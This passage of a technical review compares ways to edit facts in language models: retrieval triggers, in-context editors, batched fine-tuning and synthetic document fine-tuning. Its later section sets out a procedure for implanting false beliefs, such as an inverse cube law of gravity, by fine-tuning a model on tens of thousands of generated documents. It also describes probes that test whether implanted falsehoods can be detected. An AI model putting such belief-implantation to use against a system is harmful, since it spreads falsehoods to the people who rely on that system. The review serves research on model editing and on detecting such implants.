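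With 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, GRACE had 100% efficacy and 99.7% specificity but only 0.2% generalization. The main cause is GRACE's very small radius, which prevents misfires but also excludes nearly every paraphrase. Word overlap can't fully explain the result, since most paraphrases were closer to the edited prompts than the misleading prompts were. Storing paraphrases as extra keys helps, but it fills the memory. GRACE needed 1,682 entries for 300 CounterFact edits, and when entries with different answers overlap, GRACE shrinks their radii and can lose edits.

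PENME, the method that Rizwan and colleagues propose, trains a small network to rearrange the hidden states before measuring distances. For an edit $x$ and another prompt $z$, the training error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)\,\|x - z\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t\,\max(0,\; m - \|x - z\|)^2$$

where $t$ is 0 if $z$ is a paraphrase and 1 if it is irrelevant or belongs to another edit. Training therefore pulls paraphrases toward the edit and pushes other prompts at least a distance $m$ away. Each edit's radius is the distance to its farthest training paraphrase plus a small margin. The margin is necessary because new paraphrases tend to lie farther out than those in training, while new irrelevant prompts tend to lie closer in.

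On the same 2,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, PENME reached 90.6% generalization and 86.9% specificity, but it had an advantage over GRACE because it could learn from paraphrases and irrelevant prompts. The trigger also works less well under distribution shift. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the network on CounterFact and used it unchanged on zsRE, specificity was 71.6%, compared with 98.7% after training on zsRE. The lower figure is poor given that zsRE's unrelated questions are easy to tell apart from the edits.

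The paper's comparison with other editors deserves less weight because its table and text disagree. For MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, the table lists a perfect paraphrase score and an efficacy of 14.7%, but the text describes a low paraphrase score and high specificity.

A better trigger doesn't help the model reason from the edit. In these tests, PENME stores the new answer as a string and returns it whenever a prompt triggers the edit. Suppose an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and someone asks which language family her mother tongue belongs to. The answer should now be "Germanic", but PENME returns "English" if the question triggers the edit, and the model answers "Romance" if it doesn't. PENME can instead put the stored fact into the prompt and let the model write the reply, which makes it a form of in-context editing.

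### Facts supplied in the prompt

In-context editors such as IKE put the new fact in the prompt. IKE also adds three kinds of examples, which it finds by searching for text similar to the question. For an edit about the newest iPhone, one kind repeats the new fact, another rephrases it, and a third states a related fact that should stay the same, such as the name of the newest iPad.

The examples work against each other. Adding more neighboring facts protects the neighbors but can make the edit fail. DR-IKE, a later method, used reinforcement learning to choose the examples and rewarded only successful edits, so it learned to discard the neighboring facts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward to

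$$r = R_{\text{edit}} - \lambda_1 C_{\text{paraphrase}} - \lambda_2 C_{\text{neighbor}}$$

Here $R_{\text{edit}}$ is 1 if the model gives the new answer, and each $C$ is 1 if the model fails on a paraphrase or a neighboring fact. Their method, MO-IKE, picks examples of all three kinds one at a time and decides when to stop. The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on CounterFact use the loose scoring rule (percent):

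| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| MO-IKE | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |

Over five runs, MO-IKE's specificity averaged 63.4% and DR-IKE's 41.0%. Even with MO-IKE, the model preferred the newly stated answer for more than a third of the neighboring questions. Merely having that answer in the prompt is probably part of the cause, and it also lowered the scores of unedited models on CounterFact+.

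But this test places the edited fact before every neighboring question. In use, a search step would ideally add the fact only to questions that need it, so the specificity score mostly measures what happens when the search adds the wrong fact.

Stating a fact in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model reasons from it. Fu and colleagues developed CoT2Edit, which trains a model to reason over facts and retrieves the most similar stored fact for each question. They compared it on MQuAKE with several weight editors and with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt. On their measure of multi-hop inference, Llama-3-8B scored 92.0% with CoT2Edit, 73.6% with the weight editor AlphaEdit and 65.4% with IKE.

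The size of this lead is hard to judge because CoT2Edit's training data included 2,000 items from MQuAKE. The measure also seems lenient, since ROME scored 60.4% on it, far above the 7.4% that Zhong and colleagues found for ROME on GPT-J. Training clearly matters, though, since CoT2Edit's efficacy on CounterFact was 93.6% with training and 55.1% without it, with the same kind of search in both cases.

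If the search misses the relevant fact, the model gives the old answer from its original weights, with no sign that an update exists. This is most likely for indirect questions. The question about Big Ben, for example, has little in common with a stored sentence about the British prime minister. A miss is also more likely when a question depends on several edited facts. If the search finds each needed fact 90% of the time, independently, it finds all three facts for a question that needs three only 73% of the time.

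The search can also attach a fact the question doesn't need, because some stored fact is always the most similar. This may be one reason CoT2Edit preserved only 73.1% of the unrelated answers on zsRE with Llama-3-8B, although its training could also have changed some of them.

CoT2Edit still works well after many edits. On a task that involves editing the sentiment of a model's replies, its score with Llama-3-8B fell from 87.3% to 85.2% as the number of edits rose from 1,000 to 10,000, while AlphaEdit's fell from 76.1% to 53.1%. After a single round of training that lasts up to four hours, adding a fact takes almost no time. Answering is slower, however, because the model has to read the retrieved fact and write out its reasoning for every question. In a small timing test, answers took about 20% longer than with AlphaEdit.

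Facts stored as text should also survive later fine-tuning or compression of the model, although the model may become worse at using them. GRACE's keys are more likely to fail after such changes, because they are hidden states of one version of the model.

### Fine-tuning on all the edits together

Editing papers have long used fine-tuning as a weak baseline, but *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that, with two small changes, it matched or beat specialized editors when making many edits at once. One of the changes was to count only the tokens of the new answer toward the training error.

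In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trace much of fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method to the order of training. Editing studies usually train a model on one fact until it has learned it, then move to the next and never return, whereas ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole set several times. After 1,000 zsRE edits in the usual editing order, the model retained only 51% of the first fifth, compared with 96% of the last fifth. With repeated passes, it retained at least 97% of every fifth.

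The table shows the effect on FT-M when nothing else changed. General ability is the average percentage score on five benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

| Model | Training order | Efficacy | Generalization | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | One fact at a time | 75.3 | 67.2 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Repeated passes | 99.7 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | One fact at a time | 41.1 | 24.6 | 18.1 |
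| Mistral-7B | Repeated passes | 100.0 | 83.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One fact at a time | 58.7 | 34.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated passes | 99.8 | 77.6 | 34.3 |

The edits now worked, but the models were still badly damaged compared with before editing, when they scored between 44.8% and 58.5% on general ability. Averaging each weight update over a batch of facts repaired much of the damage.

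Yang, Tang and colleagues then tried 160 places to fine-tune in Llama-3-8B alone. Editing at nearly all of them gave almost perfect efficacy, much as Hase and colleagues had found with ROME, but the choice of place affected performance on paraphrases and general ability. For Llama, they settled on one MLP matrix in layer 22, and they call the whole recipe LocFT-BF.

They tested it in free generation under the WILD protocol with 3,000 edits. They also added an end marker to the answers for every editor, which should reduce the trailing text that spoiled so many edits on QAEdit. The results for Llama-3-8B are as follows (percent):

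| Editor | zsRE, edited prompt | zsRE, paraphrase | CounterFact, edited prompt | CounterFact, after irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 4.2 | 3.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 |

LocFT-BF does poorly only in the right-hand column, where the prompts repeat the edited prompt word for word after a short piece of unrelated text. Two-thirds of the edits fail there. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 99.7% to 11.8%. Training with random text in front of the prompts, as MEMIT and AlphaEdit do, raised the scores to 50.9% for Llama and 44.9% for Qwen. Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the test's unusual design rather than to a limit of fine-tuning. But people often ask questions after other text, so this is a real weakness, and more varied training only partly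 fixes it.

LocFT-BF does very well with many edits. After 100,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than most editing studies use, efficacy on the edited prompts was 99.8% and general ability had fallen only from 64.8% to 62.5%. But generalization to paraphrases was 57.6%, so a wide gap remained.

LocFT-BF's advantage over sequential editors comes partly from training on all the facts together. When a new fact arrives, the developer has to retrain on the whole collection, either immediately or once a batch of new facts has built up. LocFT-BF took about 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit on Llama-3-8B. If that rate held, retraining from scratch after each of 3,000 edits would take about 14 days in total. Retraining after every hundred edits would be practical, taking about three and a half hours in total, but it would delay corrections.

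The study measures general ability instead of specificity and doesn't test multi-hop questions, and both omissions are important. Ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to neighboring facts in EVOKE, and good MMLU scores can't show that LocFT-BF avoids this.

### Documents that assume the new fact

All these methods start from a sentence or two about the fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning gives the model a much larger body of text, as though the fact had been common knowledge when it was trained. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure:

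1. They start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
2. A language model plans and writes varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and then revises them.
3. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model on the mixture with LoRA.

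Each synthetic document begins with a tag that the model doesn't learn to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one per copy of the model. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival tour, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared the documents with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts, using three measures of how deeply a model believes a fact:

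- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in other tasks. A model that has learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the fact survives a challenge. In one test, the prompt told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.
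- Internal representation is whether the model's hidden states for the new claim resemble those for true statements. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, makes the comparison.

Training on documents did well on generality and robustness for all but the most absurd facts. Prompting also did well on generality, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often installing one aspect of a fact without the rest. Slocum and colleagues also tested six facts in Qwen3-32B with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the facts learned from documents.

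Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the false claims as true, whether the model had learned them from documents or been given them in a prompt. Since prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure, passing this probe is weak evidence that a model believes a claim. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained stricter probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones learned from documents. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be picking up other traces left by the synthetic text.

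The comparison with AlphaEdit is unequal. Synthetic documents gave the model about 20 million tokens per fact, while AlphaEdit received a list of short statements. AlphaEdit is also designed to replace one object with another, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into sentences of that form. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each statement didn't consistently improve its results, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference in results. The results are good evidence that AlphaEdit is poorly suited to teaching a model a complicated story, but weaker evidence about changing a single fact such as Darrieux's mother tongue.

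The variety of the documents seems to matter more than the size of the weight change. With the number of training texts fixed at 40,000, paraphrases of the description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. Direct questions alone would not have revealed the difference. Rank-one LoRA updates also implanted facts well after ten passes through the documents, so low rank alone can't explain why ROME's edits are shallow. What the editor trains the model to do probably matters more.

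Training on documents fails when a fact conflicts with too much of what the model already knows. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained around 60% of the variation in success on most measures. Most genuine corrections should be easier to implant than these absurd claims.

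A model trained on documents might also be only acting as if they were true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern and notes that a belief may appear in only some contexts. Slocum and colleagues offer some evidence against role-play. When they told an unedited model to pretend that a fact was true, it did so in answer to direct questions but stopped when told to scrutinize its reasoning. Models trained on documents usually kept affirming the fact under that instruction. The inverse cube law example shows that dependence on context is still a problem.

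The tests also don't show how far the training affects neighboring facts, such as whether a model taught to give 450°F for baking cakes also changes its temperature for bread. Cost is the clearer obstacle, since writing the documents cost between $16 and $80 per fact, depending on the model that wrote them. At that rate, 1,000 separate facts would need 20 billion tokens of text and cost $16,000 to $80,000 before any training. Far fewer documents can be enough for plausible facts, since the effect usually appears between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

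*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines documents with prompting by training a model on only 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated in the system prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model gave up the belief when a user pushed back over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, with nothing in the prompt, resisted this pushback better.
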